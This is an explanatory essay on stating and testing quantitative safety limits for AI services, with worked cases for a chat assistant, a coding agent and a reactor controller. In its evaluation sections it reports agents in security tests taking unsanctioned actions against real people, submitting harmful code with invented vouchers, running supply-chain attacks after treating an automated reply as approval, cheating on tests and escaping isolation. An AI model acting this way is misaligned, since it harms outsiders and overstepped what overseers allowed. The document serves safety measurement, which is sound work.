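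Butler and Finelli also considered ways to reduce the testing. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this also needs far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours and do so independently, they fail together about once in a billion hours. But to show that they are independent, an engineer would have to measure how often they fail together, and that rate is too low to measure. And in an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

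In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined what an assessor is entitled to believe. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for a year without failing, the chance that it runs for another year without failing is only 50%, and the chance that it runs for another century without failing is about 1%. Better development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof can all increase confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that none of these could support figures like 10⁻⁹.

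The argument is sound, but it applies only to establishing a single very low number from failure-free running. Most replies to it change one of those conditions.

#### Splitting the claim

A developer can test an agent and its guard separately. The agent in the example proposes a dangerous action 53 times a year. If the guard misses at most 0.019% of them, the service meets the limit of 0.01 harm events a year. Showing that takes about 15,800 dangerous test cases without a miss, which a software team could run in a day. Showing that dangerous proposals occur in at most 53 episodes a year takes about 62,000 episodes without one, or three weeks of traffic. Each of these two bounds has a 5% chance of error, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence.

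So three weeks of traffic and 15,800 test cases replace 300 years. But the calculation multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the test cases resemble the dangerous actions the agent actually proposes. If the agent and guard share a weakness, the guard's real miss rate may be thousands of times higher than in the test. Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs applies here too, because the claim depends on independence that nobody has measured at the required level. Someone also has to check those three weeks of traffic for dangerous proposals without relying on the guard's log, which omits the ones it misses.

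In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues count a missed sign as a safety violation only if the component also fails to warn that it may be wrong. They argue that a safety case should include evidence from such checks during operation, because test results alone may not justify the target. They also defend assigning probabilities to a learned component's systematic failures, because the component almost certainly contains faults and one can estimate how often real inputs will trigger them.

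#### Running at great scale

AI services also accumulate hours much faster than the software of 1993 did. With the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported for August 2026, reaching three billion instance-hours would take about 11 years. That is no longer absurd, but models rarely stay in use that long. Collecting evidence this way is also uncomfortable, because the public bears the risk while the company gathers the data.

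#### Lowering a proven limit in steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider robots and self-driving cars. Most of the data from a safe system contain little information about its failures, which they call the "curse of rarity". Simulation can supply more data, but it may understate the risk because the simulated world differs from the real one. Proving that a complex AI system is safe in every situation isn't practical, so they propose proving that its failure probability is below some threshold, then improving the system and lowering the threshold step by step.

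This plan seems sensible, but it is a research agenda and includes no worked proof for a complex system. Any statistical proof would still need samples that represent the real world, and would run into the three-billion-hour problem again if the threshold is low enough. Units are also a problem, because He and colleagues define risk as the probability of failure in a scenario, meaning a sequence of events, but give examples of acceptable limits per flight hour for aircraft and per item for robots that handle objects. Comparing the risk with these limits requires knowing how long a scenario lasts and how many items it includes.

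### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether harm happened discards information about near misses. A language model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, and a single try would almost certainly look safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each test query comes to producing a harmful behaviour, and uses the riskiest queries to forecast what will happen with many more.

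They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred or a thousand queries from the same source as the real traffic.
2. Estimate p for each query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
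4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer queries.

The line is straight because Jones and colleagues assume that the extremes follow a Gumbel distribution. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, shows that under fairly general conditions the distribution of extremes approaches one of three shapes, including the Gumbel.

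In practice, the line means that log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Imagine that the riskiest query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and it keeps falling by a third:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
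| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Adding up the probabilities over all queries gives about 1.3 harm events per million, and more than half of that comes from the riskiest query in every 10,000. An ordinary test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harm, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. The forecast is over 2,000 times lower, so if the line holds, the method can estimate much rarer harm from the same queries.

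#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among the queries, the share of queries above some threshold, and the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

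In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. In a second set, they gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid a shutdown.

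The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Top-ten line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
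| Multiple choice: share above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The top-ten line was better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Larger samples helped. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of those about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten.

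Most of these experiments used the probability of one harmful text or of a keyword in it, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 10,000 queries, sampling at least 100 answers to each and checking whether they contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

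#### What the method assumes

The main assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the mix changes, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. The fit also depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can give a different forecast. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins.

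The method also doesn't produce an upper limit. In the experiments on dangerous substances, 34% of the forecasts of the highest probability were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A safety bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Until then, we can use a forecast to warn that a service will probably exceed its limit, but not to certify that the service meets it.

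The researchers tested forecasts up to about a thousand times beyond the sample size and believe the method would extend further. For the example service, forecasting one year's 26 million tasks from 10,000 test tasks is a 2,600-fold extrapolation, somewhat past the tested range. Forecasting a century's tasks would require a 260,000-fold extrapolation.

An agent's task is also much harder to sample than a single reply. Running 10,000 tasks 500 times each takes 5 million runs, or about ten weeks of the service's traffic. This is far less than 300 years, but 500 runs can't distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero. If a service causes only one harm event a century, even the ten riskiest of those tasks would probably show no harm in any run, so there would be no data to fit a line to. The method is therefore most useful for services whose failures are rare but still show up in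 repeated runs. For safer services, a developer would need a way to calculate small probabilities directly, which is hard when the harm depends on a long series of actions.

### Reading a figure per run

Published safety figures for agents are mostly shares of test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), for example, covers July tests of seven models on two simulated computer networks, where an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious attempt, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

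These numbers give 8.2% of runs, or 0.16 actions per run. They answer different questions, and neither describes any one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The five models averaged only nine runs each, too few to show that any of them is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

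The 122 runs were not independent. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. Treating the runs as independent would give the 8.2% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, which is too narrow because they amount to fewer than 122 independent trials. Nobody can calculate a valid interval without knowing which runs influenced which.

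The number of harm events also depends on how the specification defines them. There were 19 if it forbids any unsanctioned action against an outsider, but there may have been none if it forbids only successful attacks.

#### From runs to hours

Converting the August figure to an hourly rate requires the total instance-hours in all 122 runs, including the clean ones. The number of runs isn't enough, because run lengths vary greatly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a different AISI test, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If 8% of each model's runs had gone wrong, the hourly rate would have been about 0.5% for the faster model and 0.2% for the slower one. These run lengths don't apply to the August test, which used other challenges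 and models.

#### From runs to real tasks

Converting to real tasks is harder because the test conditions were unusual. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

An operator would need to know the share of real tasks that resemble the test, the rate on those tasks with the normal safeguards on, and the rate on all other tasks. Suppose one task in 100,000 in the example service resembles the AISI challenge, and the agent misbehaves in 8.2% of those tasks. They alone would cause about 22 harm events a year. The safeguards might greatly reduce that figure, and the other 99,999 tasks in every 100,000 could add to it. The AISI test measures neither effect.

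#### The September figures

In September, AISI tested whether models would attack the software supply chain, meaning the outside code that programs rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

The percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48, though larger tests could give the same figures. If there were 48 runs per model, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as about 6% despite its observed rate of zero, so the test could barely distinguish it from GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the others is much larger than chance would explain, provided the runs were independent.

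The September figures count a run with two completed attacks once, so they can be compared with a share of runs but not with actions per run. August's count also included failed attempts on the live internet, whereas September's includes only completed attacks in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3% and 6.3% therefore don't show that it got worse.

Converting the September figures would again require the run lengths and the share of real tasks that offer a similar opportunity. When GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to attack, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A real user might have refused. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which could push the rate in either direction. The wording of the instructions mattered too, since GPT-6 Astra attacked only occasionally after AISI spelled out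 that only the listed local systems were in scope.

#### The right denominator

A percentage is more useful if the publisher also gives the counts. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's tests for cheating in July, writes that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. If the runs were independent, those counts give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% isn't clearly different.

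Counts can still mislead if they come with the wrong denominator. After Claude models broke into outside organisations during security tests, Anthropic searched its past transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Dividing 4 by 9.2 million gives one incident per 2.3 million transcripts, but this isn't a meaningful harm rate. The rate over all transcripts was lower, because the scan flagged only some of them. All four incidents happened in evaluations from one partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, so the rate in those evaluations was far higher.

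A small number of successes also proves little. Finding four out of four known incidents is compatible, at the 95% level, with a search that misses about half of incidents.

The closest published figure to a rate per real task comes from OpenAI, which simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, reports 34 higher-severity flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A flag marks behaviour that looks seriously wrong, which may not be a harm event under a given specification, and the tasks are OpenAI's own coding work.

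Even if this simulation had produced no flags in its 54,218 tasks, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of one in 18,000 tasks. At the example service's volume, that limit would allow about 1,450 harm events a year.

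## Writing the bound: three worked cases

A testable bound must state its unit and the amount of operation it covers. Published thresholds for advanced AI offer little to copy, because most limit what a model can do but don't state how much people will use it.

### Units in published thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold marks an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a model needs more safeguards. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, so it must specify a time period. For AI they suggest 12 months, which fits the yearly business cycle. They add that a shorter period calls for a lower limit because it contains less of the total risk. If such a threshold covers all use of a system, it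 is a limit per service-year.

For now, though, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Companies would use a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, by modelling how a capability leads to harm. After convening experts, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reached the related conclusion that quantitative risk tiers clarify how hazardous capabilities relate to expected harm.

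A capability threshold chosen this way depends on an assumed amount of use, even if nobody writes the assumption down. Suppose a company tolerates 0.01 expected attacks a year and estimates that a model with a certain ability would cause one attack a year per billion users. With 10 million users, the model just meets the limit. With 100 million, it exceeds the limit tenfold, although its abilities haven't changed.

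Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, define their recommended thresholds mostly by capability. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model is "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack. They suggest adding likelihood estimates later, such as a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control of an AI system. This example gives no time period, so the increase could be over a month or a decade. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, considers how many patients are exposed when it evaluates a medical device in clinical trials, along with how likely the device is to malfunction and how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient.

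In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires them to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and the tiers may also include risk estimates. Separately, developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and one permitted format is "X-Y%" multiplied by "X-Y EUR damage". That format doesn't specify a time period, and neither does the AI Act's definition of risk.

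The Code takes some account of growing use. It lists user access and the computing power a model uses in operation among the possible triggers for extra evaluations, and developers have to review their frameworks at least every 12 months. Developers also have to apply a safety margin, but the Code's examples of what it should cover are new capabilities, weak tests and failing safeguards, not a tenfold rise in users. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable but have to fix their criteria in advance. Even if they fix a tier in advance, the yearly harm can still change with the amount of use.

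Developers' own safety frameworks are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, which is a bigger problem than a missing unit.

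Those scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and some have since changed. Anthropic's earlier policies tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company released a substantially different version in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has chapters on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix with notes on the old safety levels. A periodic risk report would be a natural place to publish a harm rate with the number of instances.

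The same gap appears in guidance on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system is acceptable because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The comparison is valid only if both scores cover the same amount of operation. If 0.18 were the chance of harm in one month and 0.25 the limit for a year, the system would have a 91% chance of causing harm within the year.

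### A procedure

An operator can avoid these gaps by writing a bound in seven steps.

1. *Name the harm event.* Two reviewers with the same records should arrive at the same count.
2. *Ask what the harm scales with.* Imagine doubling one quantity, such as requests, running hours or start-ups, while everything else stays the same. If the harm doubles too, that quantity is a candidate for the unit.
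3. *Decide whether the system is a source of hazard or a guard.* A source needs a limit on how often it does something dangerous. A guard needs a limit on the probability that it misses a demand, which for hardware is PFDavg.
4. *Set a limit for the whole service per year.* This caps the harm to the public at any speed and any number of instances.
5. *Convert the limit into a unit that somebody can check.* Divide the yearly limit by the expected number of units in a year. The best unit is countable, large enough to contain the harm, hard to shrink and unaffected by speed.
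6. *State the speed and the number of instances assumed.* Without them, nobody can reverse the conversion.
7. *List the changes that force a recalculation.* Growth belongs on this list, along with changes to the system itself.

The yearly limit is a value judgement, so it can't be settled by calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose such limits in three main ways: they look at the risks people already accept, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Using the same unit for all these limits makes the disagreement easy to see but doesn't resolve it.

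A yearly limit also depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to their sum. An AI operator with several kinds of harm to limit can likewise set one total and divide it among them, so that adding a category doesn't raise the total.

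The EU Code provides a legal basis for the list of changes, because it requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Lee and colleagues name changes that can invalidate earlier evidence: model updates, retraining, new data, changes to the software around the model, and connections to new tools. They also warn that an outside supplier may update a model without the operator's control. An operator should also list increases in the number of instances or their speed, and changes in the mix of work.

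The limits in the following three cases illustrate how to do the conversion. They are not recommended safety levels.

### A chat assistant

One case is an assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day and can't take actions in other systems. The harm event is giving a user workable instructions for making a weapon that can kill many people.

This harm scales with the number of dangerous requests. Doubling the assistant's speed or adding servers wouldn't change how many people ask for such instructions. The danger comes from the user, and the assistant's ability to refuse acts as the guard, so each dangerous request is a demand.

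Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains one dangerous request. A year's 3.65 billion conversations then contain 36,500 such requests. If the company's limit is, for illustration, one workable answer a year, the assistant may fail on at most one dangerous request in 36,500.

The company could state the same limit as one in 3.65 billion conversations, but that figure is harder to check and easier to meet without reducing harm. By the rule of three, checking it directly takes about 11 billion conversations without a workable answer, which is three years of traffic. Checking the limit per dangerous request takes about 110,000 test requests, provided they resemble the real ones. If the company builds the assistant into a weather app that adds 90 million harmless conversations a day, the rate per conversation falls tenfold, but users receive as many dangerous answers as before.

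The bound in this case should state how many dangerous requests it assumes, because speed and the number of instances hardly matter. Someone who tries 20 wordings of a request makes 20 requests. If a technique for getting around the refusals spreads online and ten times as many people try, the company should expect ten workable answers a year even if the assistant refuses as reliably as before. The number would probably be higher, because the technique is designed to make refusals fail. The company therefore has to monitor the number of dangerous requests and recalculate the bound when it rises.

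#### Answers or attacks?

The company could instead define the harm event as an attack that uses the assistant's instructions. Koessler and colleagues note that events that might lead to harm are usually easier to estimate than the harm itself, but it is harder to decide how many of them are acceptable. If one workable answer in 10,000 led to an attack, one workable answer a year would mean an average of one attack every 10,000 years. Nobody has data that could establish that rate, so the company would have to guess at the number of attacks even if it measured the number of answers.

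Counting answers also solves a problem with the yearly period. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside a 12-month window. A workable answer counts in the year the assistant gives it, no matter when an attack follows. An operator who prefers to count attacks can solve the same problem by assigning each attack to the year of the answer that made it possible.

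Some users could have found the instructions elsewhere, which further complicates the limit. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the *marginal risk*, the increase in risk that the AI causes. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include other AI systems, and a company that includes its competitors' reckless systems can use them to excuse taking similar risks. Raman and colleagues share this worry about comparing each new model with those already available, and Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors. Counting every workable answer avoids the choice of baseline, but it includes some answers that made no difference, so the limit is stricter than necessary.

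The assistant can harm people in other ways, such as by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. That harm scales with the number of questions about doses, and the person asking has no bad intent, so it needs its own calculation and share of the yearly limit.

### A coding agent with access to live services

In this case, the example service from the earlier sections, with its 1,000 instances, is a coding agent that can change live customer databases. A harm event occurs when the agent destroys or alters a customer's live data without permission, and each affected customer counts as one event.

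Unlike the chat assistant, the agent can cause this harm by itself during an ordinary task, so it is a source of hazard. The harm scales with the amount of work that touches live data. The illustrative limit is 0.01 expected harm events per service-year, or one a century.

The table converts this limit for the current service and for one that runs ten times as many instances at ten times the speed, and so does a hundred times the work.

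| Unit | Limit today | Limit with 10 times the speed and 10 times the instances |
|---|---|---|
| Service-hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instance-hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Task | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Action | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The limit per instance-hour falls by a factor of ten, because the service accumulates ten times as many instance-hours. The limits per task and per action fall by a factor of a hundred, because the numbers of tasks and actions increase with both speed and the number of instances.

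If the company expands but keeps its old limit per task, it allows one harm event a year instead of one a century. If it keeps its old limit per instance-hour, it allows one every ten years. An annual review would catch the mistake too late, because the expanded service at the old rate per task would use up its yearly allowance in less than four days.

#### Adding a guard that misses 1%

Suppose a guard checks the agent's actions and misses 1% of the dangerous ones. The agent can then make 100 dangerous proposals for every one that causes harm, so its own limits become 100 times looser:

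| Unit | Dangerous proposals allowed today | Dangerous proposals allowed after the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Service-year | 1 | 1 |
| Instance-hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Task | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Action | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |

After the expansion, the limit per task with the guard is the same as today's limit without one, because the hundredfold increase in work cancels the guard's gain.

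The guard isn't enough even today. At the earlier rate of about 53 dangerous proposals a year, the service still causes 0.53 harm events a year, 53 times the limit. After the expansion it would cause 53 harm events a year.

The company could make the agent propose dangerous actions 53 times less often, improve the guard by the same factor, or limit the agent's access to live data. Suppose only 2% of tasks need live data, and the agent does the rest on an isolated copy where mistakes affect nobody. If dangerous proposals are spread evenly over all tasks, about one a year would involve live data, and the guard would reduce the harm to 0.0105 events a year, just above the limit. Limiting access therefore reduces harm almost as much as the 53-fold improvement in the agent, and is probably easier.

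The weak point of that estimate is its assumption that dangerous proposals are spread evenly across tasks. Tasks that need live data, such as repairing a customer's database, probably lead to dangerous proposals more often than writing tests does. The company would have to measure the two kinds of task separately. It also has to check that the copy is isolated, since OpenAI's agents got around their separation in July.

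#### The written bound

The company could write the bound like this:

> As an illustrative limit, the agent may cause at most 0.01 expected harm events per service-year, where a harm event is the unauthorised destruction or alteration of one customer's live data. At a maximum of 26.3 million tasks a year (1,000 instances, each handling 3 tasks and taking 600 actions an hour), this equals 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected harm events per task. If the guard misses at most 1% of dangerous proposals, the agent can make at most one such proposal per service-year and stay within the limit. The company will recalculate before it increases the number of tasks, changes the model, the guard or the agent's tools, or gives the agent live access for new kinds of work.

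The statement includes the yearly total and the number of tasks, so a customer can check the division. It also states the agent's limit separately from the guard's, so the testing team knows what to measure.

If one faulty update could damage many customers' data at once, the company also has to write down a limit on the size of a single incident.

### An AI controller for a chemical reactor

In the last case, an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year. It reads the temperature and adjusts a valve once a second. The harm event is a burst vessel, which could kill workers and neighbours.

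The harm scales mainly with running time. The reaction produces heat at its own pace, so sending ten commands a second instead of one doesn't give the reactor ten times as many chances to overheat, and may make it safer by correcting errors sooner. The action is therefore a poor unit. At one command a second, the controller sends 28.8 million a year, and a limit per command would become ten times stricter if engineers increased the frequency tenfold, although the danger hadn't grown. Successive commands also aren't separate chances of harm, because one wrong temperature reading can spoil thousands of them in a row.

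The controller is a continuous source of hazard, like a fly-by-wire system. A separate, conventional shutdown system stops the reaction if the temperature gets too high. Suppose engineers have set a limit of one burst vessel per 100,000 plant-years, and the shutdown system has an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of one in a thousand.

- Without the shutdown system, the controller could let the reactor burst at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. This is close to the lower limit of 10⁻⁹ in IEC 61508.
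- With the shutdown system, the controller may let the temperature reach the danger level 0.01 times a year, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour.

#### Start-ups need their own unit

Some of the danger arises only when the reactor starts up, because the temperature changes fast and the controller has little recent data to work from. As with takeoffs, an hourly rate can't represent this hazard properly. The engineers can divide the controller's allowance of 0.01 dangerous temperatures a year between start-ups and normal running. If the reactor starts four times a year, they might allow 0.001 per start-up, or 0.004 a year. That leaves 0.006 a year for normal running, which is 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

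Now suppose the plant changes products more often and starts up twelve times a year. The start-ups contribute 0.012, which raises the total to 0.018. The expected number of burst vessels rises to 1.8 per 100,000 years, almost double the limit, although the controller performs as before in each start-up and each hour.

The written bound should therefore state the number of start-ups and the interval between tests of the shutdown system. A PFDavg of one in a thousand with yearly tests means that the system fails dangerously about once in 500 years. If the plant tests it every three years, the PFDavg triples, and so does the expected number of burst vessels. The engineers also have to recalculate the bound if the controller's objective changes. For example, if the company lets it run the reactor hotter to increase output, the old hourly rate no longer applies, even with the same model. They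 have to recalculate too if anybody lets the AI adjust the temperature at which the shutdown system acts, because one mistake could then disable both the controller and the shutdown system.

#### One plant and fifty plants

If the company installs the same controller in 50 similar plants, each at its limit, it can expect one burst vessel in 2,000 years across all of them. That total matters to the company and to a national regulator, but the other 49 plants make no difference to somebody who lives next to one.

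Koessler and colleagues report that regulators in many industries separate *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person dies, from *societal risk*, the chance that one event kills a group of people. American nuclear regulation, for example, applies its individual limit to people within one mile of a power plant and its societal limit to the population within 50 miles. In the reactor case, a limit per plant-year protects the neighbours of each plant. A second limit for all 50 plants would control the total risk, and it matters most when one software update reaches every plant at once.

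### One limit or two?

There is a good case for using a single unit. If the speed and number of instances are fixed, a limit in one unit can be converted into any other unit, so a second number adds no information. A single number is easier to remember and compare, and it gives a company less room to quote whichever unit looks best. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk thresholds can use the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, for different dangers. A company can then spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

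If an operator had to choose one unit for a serious harm, it should be the service-year, because the limit still caps the total when the service grows. But a yearly total gives little protection to individual customers of a small service. With a limit of 0.01 harm events a year, a company that does 100,000 tasks a year is allowed a risk of one in 10 million on each task, while the coding service in the example, which does 26 million, is allowed only one in 2.6 billion.

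Pairing the yearly total with a limit per task solves this. Suppose the rule allows at most one harm event per billion tasks *and* at most 0.01 per service-year:

| Tasks a year | Harm events a year allowed by the per-task limit alone | Harm events a year allowed by both limits | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Per task |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | Equal |
| 26 million | 0.026 | 0.01 | Service-wide |
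| 2.6 billion | 2.6 | 0.01 | Service-wide |

Below 10 million tasks a year, the per-task limit protects each customer, and above that the service-wide limit caps the total. The company can choose between them without predicting how large its service will become.

The most serious objection to a service-wide limit is that it penalises success. A large company has to be safer per task than a small one doing the same work, and ten companies with 10 million tasks each are together allowed to cause ten times as much harm as one company with 100 million. The rule could even encourage a company to split up. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set one limit for the whole market and divide it among the companies.

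The objection is strongest for mild, reversible harms. If an agent occasionally misfiles an email, a service that does a hundred times the work brings a hundred times the benefit, which may justify a hundred times as many misfiled emails. A per-task limit is enough there. Koessler and colleagues likewise accept that greater benefits can justify a higher threshold. For harm that customers can't reverse, or that affects people who never chose to use the service, growth is a weaker justification for more harm, and the operator should use both limits.

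The best pair of limits doesn't always include a per-task limit. For the chat assistant, the better pair is a limit per dangerous request and a yearly total. For the reactor, it is a limit per plant-year and a limit for all plants together.

The service-wide limit is also easy to enforce, because a company can count its tasks as they happen. The coding company's bound assumes at most 26.3 million tasks a year, so the company can program the service to stop accepting new tasks at that number until somebody redoes the calculation.
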